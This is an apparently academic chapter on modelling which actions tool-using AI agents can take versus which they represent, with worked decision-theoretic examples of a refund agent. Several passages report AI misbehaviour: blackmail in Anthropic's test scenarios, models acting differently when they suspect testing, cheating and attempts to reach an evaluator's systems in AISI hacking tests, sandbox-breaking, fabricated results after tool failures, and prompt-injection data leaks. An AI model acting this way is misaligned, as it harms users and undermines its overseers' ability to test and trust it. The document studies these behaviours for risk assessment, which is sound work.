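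Availability can also depend on what the agent has already done. In the specification's example, a server creates a shopping basket in one call, and later calls identify the basket by a code. The agent can't add an item until it has the code, and it can't use the code once the basket has expired, perhaps after 24 hours without activity.

### Tools that can do almost anything

A list of tool names is a poor guide to the available set when one of the tools is a shell (which runs whatever commands the agent writes), a browser or a database. The Model Context Protocol includes an example tool called *execute_sql*, which takes a region and a database query, both as plain text. Its definition lists one action, running a query. If the database has 40 tables and the tool's account can add, change and delete records in each, the agent has 120 kinds of change available, before counting the different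 records and values. If the account can only read, the tool can't change anything, though its definition is the same. Checking the form of the inputs helps little, because any text counts as a query.

At the other extreme, developers can give the agent a tool with no inputs. OpenAI's guide suggests a refund tool for which the application fills in the order number, so that the language model doesn't have to supply information the application already has. But the agent can then refund only the order the application has selected.

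A shell accepts too many commands to list, but a modeller can instead list what the shell can reach: the files its account can read or change, the services that accept its credentials, and the addresses to which it can send data. *With Great Capabilities Come Great Responsibilities* (2025), a framework for governing AI agents, likewise recommends analysing an agent by what it can do, such as running code or modifying documents, rather than tool by tool, partly because a single tool server, such as the one for GitHub, covers many different actions.

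Tools can also do more together than separately. An agent that can read customer records and send email can email those records to a stranger. *Safety is Non-Compositional* (2026) represents such combinations with a *hypergraph*, here a set of rules stating that certain capabilities together produce another. One starts with the agent's tools and applies the rules until they add no new capabilities. The result, called the *closure*, contains every capability the agent can reach from those tools.

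For example, suppose that looking up an order in a shop's system reveals the customer's account number, and that anyone with an account number and database access can grant store credit. An agent that can look up orders and use the database has granting store credit in its closure, even though doing so takes two calls. If the developer removes the order lookup, granting store credit is no longer in the closure unless the customer supplies the account number. Adding or removing a tool therefore means working out the closure again. The closure is also only as complete as the rules used to derive it, and a shell would need a great many rules.

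An available action, as defined earlier, takes one output. The record should therefore mark anything in the closure that takes several outputs, since the agent would have to choose well at each step.

### Recording availability

That definition makes every action either available or unavailable, which is too coarse for a payment service that sometimes times out. It is more accurate to record the probability that a particular call brings about the action in a particular state of the environment. These probabilities will later go into the execution rule, which gives the true probabilities of what follows each output.

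Suppose the refund agent made 200 refund calls in October, when its credential worked, and 196 of them produced a refund. That gives a probability of 0.98. The company revoked the credential on 12 November, and all 50 calls since then have failed. Putting the two periods together gives 196/250, or about 0.78, which is wrong for both. The record needs a row for each state:

| Action and call | State | Probability | Evidence |
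|---|---|---|---|
| Refund, by the refund tool | Credential valid | 0.98 | 196 of 200 calls in the October log |
| Refund, by the refund tool | Credential revoked | 0 | Permission record of 12 November; 50 failed calls since |
| Escalate, by the escalation tool | Normal | Close to 1 | All calls in the October and November logs |
| Store credit, by the database tool | Normal | Close to 1 | Test calls on a dummy account, 1 December |

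The agent's own credence is separate from all of these figures and is still 0.95 for the refund tool. Whether the agent notices a tool or believes its description is also a separate question.

Permission records show what the rules allow, but not whether the service is running. Logs record what happened, but only for calls that somebody made, so the refund agent's log has nothing about the database tool. Test calls can provide the missing evidence if they do no damage, for instance by reading data or using a dummy account.

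A call designed to fail can also be informative. If a tester requests a refund for an order number that doesn't exist and the payment system returns an "order not found" error, the system has probably accepted the credential. This isn't certain, because some services look up the order before they check the credential.

### What a failed test does not show

One success proves that a call was available at that moment, but a failure may have a temporary cause, such as an outage or a credential that expired shortly before the harness was due to renew it. A refusal can also lead to permission. According to Model Context Protocol, a harness acting for a user should normally request a broader key when a server replies that the current one is too limited. The same call may then succeed. The Agentic AI Foundation, an industry body, expects long tasks to need extra privileges as new information comes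 in.

Repeating the test helps less than one might expect. If a call fails 20 times in a row, and the attempts are independent, we can find the highest success rate that would still produce such a run 5 per cent of the time:

(1 − p)^20 = 0.05, so p ≈ 0.14

The call could therefore work as often as about one time in seven. Lowering that limit to 1 per cent takes about 300 consecutive failures. The zero in the table is based more on the permission record, which shows why the calls failed, than on the 50 failures themselves.

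A test also covers only the call the tester tried. Another date format might have worked, or the agent might have reached the same result through a browser. The refund counts as unavailable only if the agent has no other way to reach the payment system. The tester's permissions must also match the agent's, since servers may show and allow different things to different callers.

### Affordances and risk

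AI auditors often use the word *affordances* for what a deployment makes possible. *The Loss of Control Playbook* (2025) adopts Sharkey and colleagues' definition of affordances as the resources and opportunities for affecting the world that an AI system's environment gives it. Internet access and the ability to run code are examples. In the playbook, a system's capabilities limit what it could ever do, and its affordances help determine how close it gets to that limit. On this view, an action is available only if the system has both the capability and the affordances for it. For example, to run a shell command, an agent needs a language model that can write the command and a shell that will run it.

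*With Great Capabilities Come Great Responsibilities* uses "affordances" for an agent's components and design, including its tools and access controls, and "capabilities" for the actions the agent can carry out with them. Capabilities in this sense are close to available actions, whereas the playbook uses the word for the abilities of the AI system itself. Someone comparing two audits should check which sense of "capabilities" each one uses.

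Risk assessors need the available set because what an agent has in mind can change much faster than what it can do. Suppose the shop handles 100,000 conversations a year, and in one out of 10,000 a dishonest customer describes the database tool and asks for store credit. If the agent complies half the time, it issues five fraudulent credits a year. An assessor who looked only at the actions the agent now has in mind would predict none. Disconnecting the database tool from the harness would prevent these fraudulent credits, however persuasive the customers were.

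A post on the Model Context Protocol blog (2026) similarly describes agents with unrestricted shell access as "one injected instruction away" from leaking data. It argues that the risk belongs to the whole session, not to any one server, because users often combine tools from several servers. It quotes a proposal to label each tool by whether it reads private data, takes in untrusted content or can send data out, and to stop an agent from doing all three in one run. This would require an inventory of what the tools can do together, whatever the agent intends.

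The playbook recommends limiting permissions when an agent needs a powerful tool for its job, which reduces the set of available actions without removing the tool. It also warns that future AI systems might manipulate people into giving them more access. An assessor who takes that possibility seriously would include actions that need only one more approval and note who could approve them.

Models sometimes take actions that nobody listed for them, such as breaking out of a sandbox (a closed-off test environment). Pogorelec (2026), in *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior*, reports less of this behaviour from Claude Mythos 5.2, which Anthropic released in November 2026. This finding is about what the model does, so it doesn't show that fewer actions are available to it.

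## Finding out which actions the agent represents

In the refund example, we assumed that the agent has the escalation and refund tools in mind but not the database tool. With a real agent, a modeller has to find out which tools it has in mind. Tool definitions aren't enough to determine this, because an agent can overlook a tool they include or call one they don't. Testing which calls succeed isn't enough either, because the agent may not know the results.

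### What it takes to represent an action

*Options as mentalia* requires that an agent has a course of behaviour in mind, takes it to be feasible, and represents it "with first-person guidance". The last condition seems to exclude behaviour a person merely knows about. For example, someone may know every turn of a neighbour's drive to work, and be able to drive it, without the route guiding anything she does.

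According to the paper, option sets are likely to be finite, because an agent has to generate each representation and can hold only so many. The paper also says that an agent's information and its conception of itself and its abilities influence which representations it generates. A language model gets information from both the conversation and its training, so it may have ideas about tools that are unrelated to the current deployment.

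Attempting an action is evidence that the agent represents it, and so is a shift in the agent's other choices when the action becomes more or less attractive. If the agent believes the action is feasible, its behaviour should also respond to evidence about whether the action would work. Including a tool's definition in the model's input isn't enough, since the definition may not affect what the model writes. The model's ability to describe the tool correctly when asked is also weaker evidence, because it shows that the model knows about the tool but not that the tool affected any choice.

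The usual formal description of agents has no obvious way to represent mistakes about which actions exist. *LLM-based Agents Suffer from Hallucinations* (Lin, Ning et al., 2025) distinguishes the true state of the environment from the agent's *belief state*, its picture of that environment, and makes the agent's plans depend on the belief state. An agent can therefore be wrong about whether the lights are on. But the description has a single action space, with no separate set for the actions the agent believes it has. It can represent a call to a tool that doesn't exist only as a piece of text, which is one more reason to describe options as outputs.

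### Tools the agent represents but lacks

The clearest evidence that agents represent actions they can't perform comes from tests that withhold the necessary tool. In *The Reasoning Trap*, Yin, Sha and colleagues (2025) built such a test, SimpleToolHalluBench, from 296 tools. For each tool, they had ChatGPT-4o write a request that could be answered only with that tool, such as a question about the current time in a named town. The model being tested gets no tools in one task and an irrelevant tool in the other, such as a calculator for a question about the weather. In both tasks, the right response is to state that the necessary tool is missing. Another language model judges whether the response instead invents or misuses a tool.

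| Model | Hallucination rate with no tool (%) | With an irrelevant tool (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B, standard version | 34.8 | 54.7 |
| Qwen2.5-7B, trained to call tools directly | 41.4 | 63.6 |
| Qwen2.5-7B, trained to reason and then call tools | 90.2 | 100.0 |
| Qwen3-32B, reasoning off | 5.1 | 46.6 |
| Qwen3-32B, reasoning on | 8.8 | 50.7 |

The two trained versions of Qwen2.5-7B had the same training data, rewards and settings, and differed only in whether they had to reason before acting. Yin and colleagues conclude that the reasoning step is most closely associated with the increase. But the version that reasoned also learned its task much better, with a final reward of 0.45 compared with 0.28, which could explain some of the difference. Training the same model on school mathematics, with no tools involved, also raised both rates, so practice at calling tools can't be the whole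 explanation.

These rates don't directly measure how often a model represents an unavailable action as an option. A model that writes a call and waits for the result is treating the call as feasible. If it also writes the result itself, it isn't relying on any tool and may only be continuing a familiar pattern of text. A model that sends a weather query to a calculator is calling a tool it has, but is wrong about what the call will achieve. A decision-theoretic model should represent this error as a wrong credence, not an extra option.

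Soni (2026), in *ToolFailBench*, encountered the same ambiguity in a test of 1,000 tasks. Two small models made no valid tool calls on the tasks that required one, yet several of their answers named a tool as the source of plausible-looking figures. One of these models' lack of valid calls may be partly due to the software that reads them. The 19 models in the main comparison invented data after a real call on only 0.13 to 2.42 per cent of the tasks that needed a tool.

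Leading models rarely get a tool's name wrong under ordinary conditions, as *The Tool Decathlon* (2025) found on long tasks across many applications. That may be because ordinary tools have the names the models expect. In *Understanding and Mitigating Hallucination Escape in Tool-Using LLM Agents*, Qi, Tang and colleagues (2026) renamed the correct tool for each of about 1,000 requests but kept its description. For example, a tool for booking flights became "trip_reservation", with the description "Book a flight for a specific destination". The share of requests on which GPT-6.1 Sol chose a wrong or non-existent tool rose from 3.9 to 19.6 per cent, and for Kimi K3 from 4.9 to 26.7 per cent. The models answered without extended reasoning, so the figures may differ when they reason first.

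Qi and colleagues removed the tool list to find out where the wrong names came from, then had six open models each write ten calls for every one of 300 requests. On average, a model's most frequent tool name for a request appeared in 61 to 78 per cent of its attempts. They then restored the list but replaced the model's preferred tool with an equivalent under another name. Llama 3.1 8B chose wrongly on 18 per cent of the requests where its preference had been weakest and 79 per cent of those where it had been strongest. When the list matched its preference, the error rate stayed near 5 per cent however strong the preference was.

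This is good evidence that some represented actions come from training and persist even when the tool list contradicts them. As further evidence, strengthening the models' attention to the current list in cases of conflict reduced the average error rate across six versions of the tool definitions by 23.6 percentage points. A modeller can reuse the elicitation step by removing the refund agent's tool list, having it write calls for typical requests, and noting which names recur. The agent is likely to make those calls if the shop later renames its refund tool.

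### Tools the agent has but passes over

Each wrong choice after a renaming also means that the agent passed over a tool that would have worked. Agents pass over tools even when nothing has been renamed. In ToolFailBench, the 19 models made no valid call on 11.8 to 28.5 per cent of the 750 tasks that required a tool. The models were probably aware of the tools in most of these cases, since each field had only nine and the instructions specified when to call one. Soni chose questions for which a model might remember a plausible but wrong answer, so the models may often have judged the tool unnecessary.

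It is more plausible that an agent has overlooked an available action when its list of tools is long. In *OSWorld-MCP* (2025), a test of computer use, Gemini 2.5 Pro completed 20.5 per cent of tasks when a filter selected the relevant tools, and 15.5 per cent when it could choose from all 158. The paper attributes the drop to the long list, which made the model less likely to use any tool. According to *Try, Check and Retry* (2026), every model tested performed worse as the number of candidate tools rose from under 10 to 20, and the smaller models declined most.

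Other experiments found no such decline. In *ToolDreamer* (2025), GPT-4.1 performed about equally well with anything from 10 to 128 tools, the most its provider allowed. In *InData* (2025), a study of data analysis, large models did better with all 100 tools than with only the tools they needed, while smaller models did worse. The results may differ because of the kind of tool added. *ToolDreamer* padded its lists with irrelevant tools chosen at random, while *How Many Tools Should an LLM Agent See?* (2026) cites earlier work in which accuracy fell as catalogues grew or as similar tools were added. An agent may find a refund tool more easily among a hundred tools for unrelated jobs than among five tools with "refund" in their names.

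Lower accuracy doesn't prove that an agent overlooked the right tool, because it may have considered that tool and preferred another. Experiments that vary the order of the list help to separate these possibilities. In *Which Metadata Matters for LLM Tool Selection in MCP?*, Li, Qiao and Gao (2026) gave five models pairs of tools that did the same job. When the two tools for placing an order differed only in their names, all five models picked the first on the list in 92 to 100 per cent of trials. This might mean that they never considered the second.

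Li and colleagues also ran a test that points the other way. They gave one of two email tools an extra field for copying in another person. When the request didn't call for a copy, the five models picked the first-listed tool in 81 to 100 per cent of trials. When it did, all five chose the tool with the extra field every time, even when it was listed second. The models must have processed the details of both tools and used the order mainly to break ties. A decision-theoretic model should therefore keep both tools in the option set and add a small bonus for the first position.

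Some models show no sign of having compared their options. In *PriceBench*, Kireyev (2026) asked 28 language models to choose between two hotels that differed in price, quality and location, and presented every choice in both orders. Five small models took whichever hotel came first in 88 to 100 per cent of cases. Their choices are no evidence of how they value price or quality, and give no reason to think that they represented the second hotel as an option.

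The direction of the position bias can also change. In *Advertising to Agents* (2026), two small OpenAI models favoured the first of two identical listings by 72 percentage points, but one shifted towards the second when praise appeared beside a limit too small for the request. *What Is Your AI Agent Buying?* (2025) reports that an update to Gemini 2.5 Flash moved its preference from the bottom row of a shopping page to the top. A position bonus fitted to one version of a model may therefore be wrong for the next.

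Offers that arrive one after another raise a separate difficulty. In the simulated market of *Magentic Marketplace* (2025), customers' agents search for restaurants or contractors, exchange messages with them and accept an offer. Most of the stronger models showed little preference for the first name in the search results, but the agents accepted the first offer they received in 60 to 100 per cent of cases, and the third almost never. When an agent has seen only one offer, it can accept that offer or wait for more, but it can't yet choose an offer that hasn't arrived. A forecaster who lists three offers as the options at that point has described the wrong decision.

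Longer search results did little to widen the agents' choices in that market. Most models contacted only a few businesses however many they found, and customers ended up worse off with 100 results than with three. Their loss was 4.3 per cent with GPT-4o and 65.4 per cent with Claude Sonnet 4. Gemini 2.5 Flash contacted every business, but this didn't make its customers better off.

### Doubting that the tools are real

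Researchers usually test agents with simulated tools, and the agents sometimes notice. *Diagnosing Tool-Selection Reasoning in LLM Agents with Canary Tools* (Anand and Chattaraj, 2026) first used tools that returned obvious placeholders. The stronger models recognised the results as synthetic and stopped work instead of making up an answer. They therefore completed fewer tasks, and they made fewer wrong calls only because they made fewer calls overall. The researchers had to replace the placeholders with realistic data before they could compare the models.

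An agent that suspects a test still represents the same calls. What changes is its view of what they will lead to. Suppose the refund agent has credence t that the customer is fictional and the shop is watching how it behaves. If the conversation is real, the refund call is worth 9.7 and escalation 6, as before. In a test, let the call be worth 4 and escalation 10, because the agent expects the shop to reward caution. Then

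EU(call) = (1 − t) · 9.7 + t · 4

EU(escalate) = (1 − t) · 6 + t · 10

Escalation becomes the better option once t exceeds about 0.38. An observer who didn't know about the suspicion might conclude that the agent had overlooked the refund tool, when it had actually considered the tool and preferred to look careful.

Anthropic's 2025 blackmail experiments are the best-known evidence that models behave differently when they suspect they are being tested. In *Agentic Misalignment*, models worked for fictional companies and could, for example, learn from internal emails that a newer system was about to replace them. In one experiment, the researchers told Claude to assess whether it was in a test or a real deployment before it acted. It misbehaved more when it stated that the situation was real than when it stated that it was in a test. Willison quotes the researchers' finding that Claude Opus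 4 blackmailed "far more" in the runs it called real.

That difference doesn't show that believing the scenario was real caused the blackmail. The researchers grouped runs by what the model wrote, which may have depended on where its reasoning was already heading. Suppose that in 50 of 100 runs the model starts out inclined to blackmail. In those runs it blackmails 80 per cent of the time and, independently, calls the situation real 80 per cent of the time. In the other 50 runs, both figures are 20 per cent. The model will then blackmail in 34 of the 50 runs it calls real (68 per cent) and 16 of the 50 it calls a test (32 per cent), even though its statement has no influence on what it does.

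To show that a model's belief about being tested affects its behavior, an experimenter has to change that belief and nothing else. Rewriting the scenario to look more realistic also changes the other information the model has. Experimenters can instead steer the model's internal activity, as Apollo Research (2026) says evaluators did when they tested Claude Mythos Preview. Apollo argues that outside evaluators need access to this internal activity because a model can be aware of a test without mentioning it. However, steering intended to suppress the model's suspicion may also alter other things.

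Sorting runs by what the model writes would also become less useful if the model routinely wrote that it might be in a test. If it did so in 95 per cent of 500 runs, only 25 runs would be left for comparison. A model could also write this with any credence above zero, so a high percentage would show how often it raised the possibility, not how likely it considered the possibility to be.

The blackmail scenarios are also a poor guide to the options an agent represents because Anthropic deliberately limited the models' options and forced them to choose between failure and harm, whereas real deployments usually offer more alternatives (Fortune, 2025). The behaviour may also be out of date, since The Jerusalem Post reports that changes to Anthropic's training have brought consistent improvement in later models.

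### Four ways to measure

There are four practical ways to find out which actions an agent represents, and each tends to go wrong in its own way.

| Method | What it can reveal | Characteristic error |
|---|---|---|
| Ask the agent | Actions it can name | The question suggests an action, or the answer is untrue |
| Read its reasoning | Actions it wrote about before choosing | It considered an action without writing about it |
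| Tally attempted calls | Actions it was willing to try | It represented an action that was never the best |
| Add or remove one tool | Whether that tool affects the choice | The change also affects how it treats other tools |

A question such as "Could you grant store credit through the database?" can't show whether the refund agent had already thought of doing so, because the question gives it the idea. An open question such as "What could you do for this customer?" is better, although it may prompt the agent to think of options it would never have thought of in an ordinary conversation. Asking is least reliable for actions the agent isn't supposed to take. In the UK AI Security Institute's tests of hacking skills, models rarely admitted to cheating when asked, according to The Decoder.

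The models in those tests didn't flag the cheating in their reasoning either, so reading that reasoning would have missed the same actions. Esakkiraja and colleagues found that probes could predict a tool call before the first word of reasoning, which also suggests that the written text can come too late to show what the model considered. Reading the reasoning can also lead to counting too many actions, since a model may list several alternatives after it has in effect settled on one.

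Attempted calls are harder to dispute, and logs can include actions that nobody thought to ask about. In one AISI test that was impossible to solve because of a set-up mistake, a model wrote and ran code on an outside service to try to reach the institute's own systems. Still, AISI treats its counts of cheating as lower bounds because the automated monitor may have missed some attempts.

A tally also misses actions that the agent represents but seldom prefers. If the refund agent follows a softmax rule with β = 1 and chooses between a refund call worth 9.7 and escalation worth 6, it escalates at the first step with probability 1/(1 + e^3.7), or about 0.024. There is a 61 per cent chance that it never escalates at that step in 20 conversations, and a modeller would need about 123 conversations to have a 95 per cent chance of seeing it do so at least once. The modeller could find out more quickly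 by looking at what the agent does after the refund call fails.

An attempt also doesn't show that the agent expected to succeed. Anand and Chattaraj planted misleading tools among an agent's real ones, for instance a copy that demands a key the agent doesn't have. They counted any call to a planted tool as an error, even if the agent was only trying it out and then switched to the real one. On tasks where the agent called a planted tool, Claude Opus 4.8 went on to call a correct one 82 per cent of the time (in only 11 tasks), and Llama 3.1 8B did so 18 per cent of the time. An agent that abandons a call at the first error may have had quite a low credence that it would work.

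Planting tools is the fourth method, and it gives the most direct evidence of influence. When Anand and Chattaraj asked GPT-4.1 to convert five miles to kilometres, it ignored the ordinary conversion tool and called a planted one described as having "research-grade" power. But the effect of a planted tool depends on which other tools are listed. GPT-4.1 called tools with this sort of inflated description on 58 per cent of tasks when the list contained only the planted tools chosen for each task, and on 29 per cent when it contained all six types of planted tool.

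Adding or removing a tool also shifts the positions of other tools in the list. To control for this, *BiasBusters* (2025) runs each request five times, rotating a list of five interchangeable tools so that each appears once in every position. Even with that precaution, an agent can represent a tool that makes almost no difference to its behaviour. Without its escalation tool, the refund agent would make the refund call at the first step every time instead of 97.6 per cent of the time, and few experiments would detect the change.

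### Unaware, doubtful or unwilling

An agent may leave an action undone because it never thought of it, doubts that it would work, or preferred something else. Statistical models of limited consideration are meant to distinguish these cases using only the agent's choices, but an experimenter can distinguish them better by changing what the agent knows.

Three hypothetical versions of the refund agent all escalate after a refund call fails. Escalating is worth 6. The *unaware* agent has never thought of the database tool. The *doubtful* agent knows about the tool but has only 0.3 credence that calling it would work. If store credit is worth 8 and a failed database call is worth 4, calling the tool is worth 0.3 · 8 + 0.7 · 4 = 5.2. The *unwilling* agent is sure that the call would work, but believes that the company dislikes giving store credit and so values store credit at 5.

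The experimenter then adds three pieces of information one at a time, each to a fresh copy of the conversation that includes the earlier pieces. The first is a neutral mention that a database tool for store credit exists. The second is a record of successful calls to the tool. If an agent doubted the tool, this record raises its credence to 0.9 and the value of the call to 7.6. The third is a statement that the company welcomes store credit.

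| Agent | After the mention | After the record of successful calls | After the company's approval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unaware | Grants credit | Grants credit | Grants credit |
| Doubtful | Escalates | Grants credit | Grants credit |
| Unwilling | Escalates | Escalates | Grants credit |

The order matters because a record of successful calls also mentions the tool, so it would change the behaviour of both unaware and doubtful agents. The mention has to be neutral for the same reason. An agent may also take the mention as a hint to use the tool, so the experimenter should mention an equally unfamiliar but useless tool in a separate run. If the agent calls the useless tool too, it is following suggestions, and its response to the database tool proves little.

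A negative result at the first step is weaker evidence than a positive one. An agent that had never heard of the database tool might give it a credence of 0.3 on learning of it, and then behave exactly like the doubtful agent. An agent's reasoning may help distinguish the two cases if the agent discussed the tool before anyone mentioned it.

*Options as mentalia* uses a slightly different criterion, which excludes actions the agent is aware of but has ruled out. Its example is a person from a disadvantaged background who has enough information to imagine becoming a doctor but can't see it as feasible for someone like her. On this account, becoming a doctor isn't one of her options. An agent with credence zero that a tool call will succeed is in the same position, while the doubtful agent, at 0.3, still represents the call as an option. The two could look alike at first in an experiment, since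 neither makes the call, but increasing the value of store credit would distinguish them. If the credit were worth 20 to the doubtful agent, the call would be worth 0.3 · 20 + 0.7 · 4 = 8.8 and the agent would try it, whereas an agent certain of failure wouldn't make the call however much the credit was worth.

Li and colleagues' experiments with email tools include a real case that looks like doubt. They gave five models two otherwise equivalent tools, but in one they renamed the field for the recipient's address from "to" to "recipient_id". The models chose that tool in only 1 to 10 per cent of trials. When the field was renamed "receiver" instead, they chose it in 35 to 51 per cent, so an unfamiliar word wasn't the problem. The researchers suggest that "recipient_id" sounds like a field for an identification number, which the request didn't supply. When they added the same description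 of the fields to both tools, the models no longer avoided the one with "recipient_id".

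## Predicting behaviour from represented options and actual results

A forecaster who knows which actions an agent represents and which calls actually work can combine them in one model, using the agent's credences to predict its choice and the true probabilities to predict the outcome. Such a model can predict that the refund agent will call a tool that doesn't work, get an error and then escalate. A model that used only the listed set or only the available set could not predict this sequence.

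### The five parts

The model describes one step of a run and then repeats. Its options are outputs, since those are what the agent directly produces.

1. The *represented set* contains the outputs the agent represents at that step. The refund agent starts with two: a call to the refund tool and a call to the escalation tool.
2. The agent's *credences* say how likely it thinks each result is, for every output in the set.
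3. A *choice rule* combines the credences with the agent's utilities and gives each output x in the set a probability, π(x).
4. The *execution rule*, E(r, m | x, s), gives the true probability that output x has the effect r and returns the message m when the environment is in state s.
5. An *update* turns the message into new credences, and may add outputs to the represented set or remove them.

The probability that the agent emits x and that r and m follow is then

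Pr(x, r, m) = π(x) · E(r, m | x, s)

The true state s appears only in the second factor, and the agent's credences affect only the first. Identical copies of the refund agent therefore make the first refund call equally often whether or not the credential works. Those calls produce a refund 98 per cent of the time when the credential works and never when the company has revoked it.

The execution rule needs both an effect and a message because the two can differ. If the payment system replies "accepted" and then loses the request, the customer doesn't receive the money, but the agent has no reason to try again and will probably announce a refund. The update therefore has to use the message rather than the effect. *When Tools Fail, Agents Fabricate* (2026), a study of agents working with faulty tools, found that 6 to 26 per cent of runs with a fault ended in a confident answer the agent had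 never obtained. These failures began when the agent first received bad data and accepted it, before any retry.

A cautious forecaster reserves a small probability, perhaps 1 per cent, for outputs outside the represented set. A strict decision-theoretic model gives these outputs probability zero, which is too low for a language model because it occasionally produces something nobody foresaw.

### The refund agent, call by call

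Suppose the refund agent looks only one call ahead. It counts a successful call as 10 and a failed one as 4, and doesn't consider what it would do after a failure. If p is its credence that the call will succeed,

EU(call) = 10p + 4(1 − p) = 4 + 6p

Escalation is worth 6, so an agent that always picks the best option calls the tool whenever p is above one third.

The agent's credence that the tool works is 0.95, but even a working tool can fail. Say the agent expects a working tool to fail on 1 per cent of calls and a broken one to fail every time. Then p is 0.95 · 0.99 = 0.9405, and the first call is worth about 9.64. (The earlier figure of 9.7 assumed that a working tool never fails.)

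The agent makes the call and gets an error, because the credential is dead. It can now revise its credence by Bayes' rule, which compares the ways the error could have come about:

P(tool works, call fails) = 0.95 · 0.01 = 0.0095

P(tool is broken, call fails) = 0.05 · 1 = 0.05

P(tool works | error) = 0.0095 / (0.0095 + 0.05) ≈ 0.16

The agent's credence that a second call would succeed is 0.16 · 0.99, or about 0.158, so the call is worth about 4.95. The agent escalates, and the escalation tool works. The predicted run is a call, an error and an escalation, which is what the agent actually does.

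The number of attempts depends heavily on how often the agent expects a working tool to fail. If it expects a working tool to fail on 20 per cent of calls, an error is weaker evidence that the tool is broken. The table shows how both versions of the agent would value another call after each error.

| Errors so far | Credence that the tool works (1% failures) | Value of the next call | Credence that the tool works (20% failures) | Value of the next call |
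|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.95 | 9.64 | 0.95 | 8.56 |
| 1 | 0.16 | 4.95 | 0.79 | 7.80 |
| 2 | 0.002 | 4.01 | 0.43 | 6.07 |
| 3 | 0.00002 | 4.00 | 0.13 | 4.63 |

Each agent stops at the first value below 6, so the one that expects frequent failures tries three times before it escalates. A quicker way to do the arithmetic is to start with odds of 19 to 1 that the tool works and multiply them by the failure rate of a working tool after each error.

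The same credences can mislead the agent in a shop where the tool works and 2 calls in 100 fail by chance. After a failed call, the agent, which expects only 1 per cent of calls to fail, concludes that the tool is probably broken and escalates, although a second call would have had a 98 per cent chance of success. A forecaster who put the tool's true state into the choice rule would wrongly predict a retry.

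With a softmax rule, the model predicts a distribution over runs. If the credential doesn't work and β is 1, the agent that expects 1 per cent of calls to fail escalates immediately in about 3 per cent of conversations, after one failed call in 72 per cent, and after two in 22 per cent. It makes three or more calls in the remaining 3 per cent.

### Planning past the next call

An agent that plans further ahead knows that it can still escalate after a failed call. For this agent, the value of failing is whatever the best later option is worth, minus the cost of the delay. If a failed call costs only 0.5 in delay, late escalation is worth 5.5, and one more call followed by escalation is worth

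10p + 5.5(1 − p) = 5.5 + 4.5p

When p is above one ninth (about 0.111), this is better than escalating immediately. The agent that expects 1 per cent failures now tries a second time, since p is 0.158 after the first error, and escalates after the second. The agent that expects 20 per cent failures still stops after three calls, because p has dropped to about 0.106, just under the threshold.

The planner doesn't need to consider longer series of retries here. Every error lowers p, so if one more call isn't worth making now, a later one won't be either. If the delay penalty is 2 instead of 0.5, late escalation is worth exactly 4, and the planner stops at the same point as the agent that looks one call ahead. The number of retries is therefore a poor measure of how far ahead an agent plans.

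Planning makes a bigger difference when the agent can check something first. Suppose a refund call times out, and the agent thinks it equally likely that the call failed, is still in progress, or went through. A single refund is worth 10 and an accidental double refund is worth 0. Calling again has an expected value of 10/3, about 3.3, so escalating, which is worth 6, is better. But suppose a reliable lookup shows which of the three happened and reduces the value by 0.5 through delay. The agent can then check first and retry only if the call failed, a plan worth 9.5. An agent that plans only one call ahead never chooses this, because the lookup alone doesn't issue a refund.

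Some agents retry an action without checking whether it has already succeeded. *Verified Tool Calls Improve LLM Agent Reliability Under Non-Atomic Failures* (2026) compared such an agent with one whose harness inspected the true state before allowing a retry. The agent without this inspection often repeated actions that had already succeeded, and adding the inspection reduced these repeats.

### How agents respond to errors

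The wording of an error is also evidence about whether the tool works, which the analysis so far has ignored. Suppose a working tool fails only by timing out, on 1 per cent of calls, while a revoked credential produces "invalid key" 95 per cent of the time and a timeout 5 per cent of the time. After a timeout, the odds that the tool works fall from 19 to 19 · 0.01/0.05 = 3.8, so the agent's credence that it works is still 0.79. A retry is worth about 8.7 if the agent is sure that the timed-out call had no effect. After "invalid key", the credence is zero and the agent escalates. A forecaster who records only that the call failed would predict the same choice in both cases.

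Real models don't always follow this pattern. *Same Error, Different Recovery* (Woo, Conde and Reviriego, 2026) studied 13 open models with between 3 and 70 billion parameters. After an error that was likely to clear up by itself, such as a dropped connection, five of six mid-sized models repeated the call in at most 37 per cent of cases, and one of the five never did. These models may have assigned a high probability to the fault lasting. But changing only where the error and the advice appeared in the conversation could also change what a model did next. Llama models did badly at stopping after errors that no retry could fix when the failed exchange was removed from the conversation. They avoided this problem when the exchange stayed and the advice followed in a new user message.

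A deployed agent, unlike a pure Bayesian, may respond differently to the same facts depending on where they appear. The update in the model therefore has to describe how the agent responds to errors as its harness presents them, and a forecaster who changes the harness should measure the update again.

Some evidence goes against Bayesian updating altogether. Woo and colleagues cite earlier work on very small models, in which a record of the failed call raised the probability of repeating it from 0.06 to 0.54. In the refund calculation, another failure can only lower the value of a retry. The models may simply have been copying the text in their context. A runtime description of the failure removed 76 per cent of the effect. These models had at most 1.7 billion parameters, so the result may not hold for leading models.

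Liu, Liu and Lu (2026), in *RetryBench*, tested agents on ambiguous timeouts like the one above. Their prompts explained that a retry was safe if it reused the request's original key, a code that lets a service recognise a repeated request and carry it out only once. They then added a second, invalid key. GPT-5.6 Luna used the valid key in 10 of 40 decisions when they labelled the invalid one "Candidate recovery key", and in 39 of 40 when they labelled it "Alternative key string". GPT-5.6 Sol and Terra used the valid key every time. Luna's credences about the keys probably depended on the label, even though the label had no effect on how the service worked.

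The experiment covered four simulated software tasks with one decision each. For longer runs, Liu and colleagues cite a test by Li (2026) in which the original request went through late. GPT-5.6 Sol duplicated the work in 65 per cent of these cases and GPT-6 Astra in 25 per cent. None of the 432 retries that reused the original key in such cases caused a duplicate. For these cases, the execution rule needs separate results for one refund and for two refunds.

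### Selected and executed actions in other formalisms

Several established formalisms contain parts of this model. *Belief-desire-intention logic*, which describes agents by what they believe, want and have committed to, can represent which options an agent believes it has. *Deliberation and its Role in the Formation of Intentions* (Rao and Georgeff, 1991) represents each world an agent considers possible as a tree. An agent that is uncertain about the facts has several trees, and the branches within each tree are its choices.

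Their example is Phil, a member of the US House of Representatives, who believes he can keep his seat, run for the Senate or retire. The formula

BEL(OPTIONAL(◇done(Sen)))

means that Phil believes he has the option of eventually running for the Senate. He doesn't take retirement seriously, so that branch appears in the trees for his beliefs and is missing from the trees for his goals. A Senate win is worth 300 to him, his House seat 200 and a Senate defeat 100, which makes running worthwhile if his chance of winning is above one half. Rao and Georgeff also adopt a condition called strong realism, under which an agent that intends an option must have it as a goal and believe that it has it.

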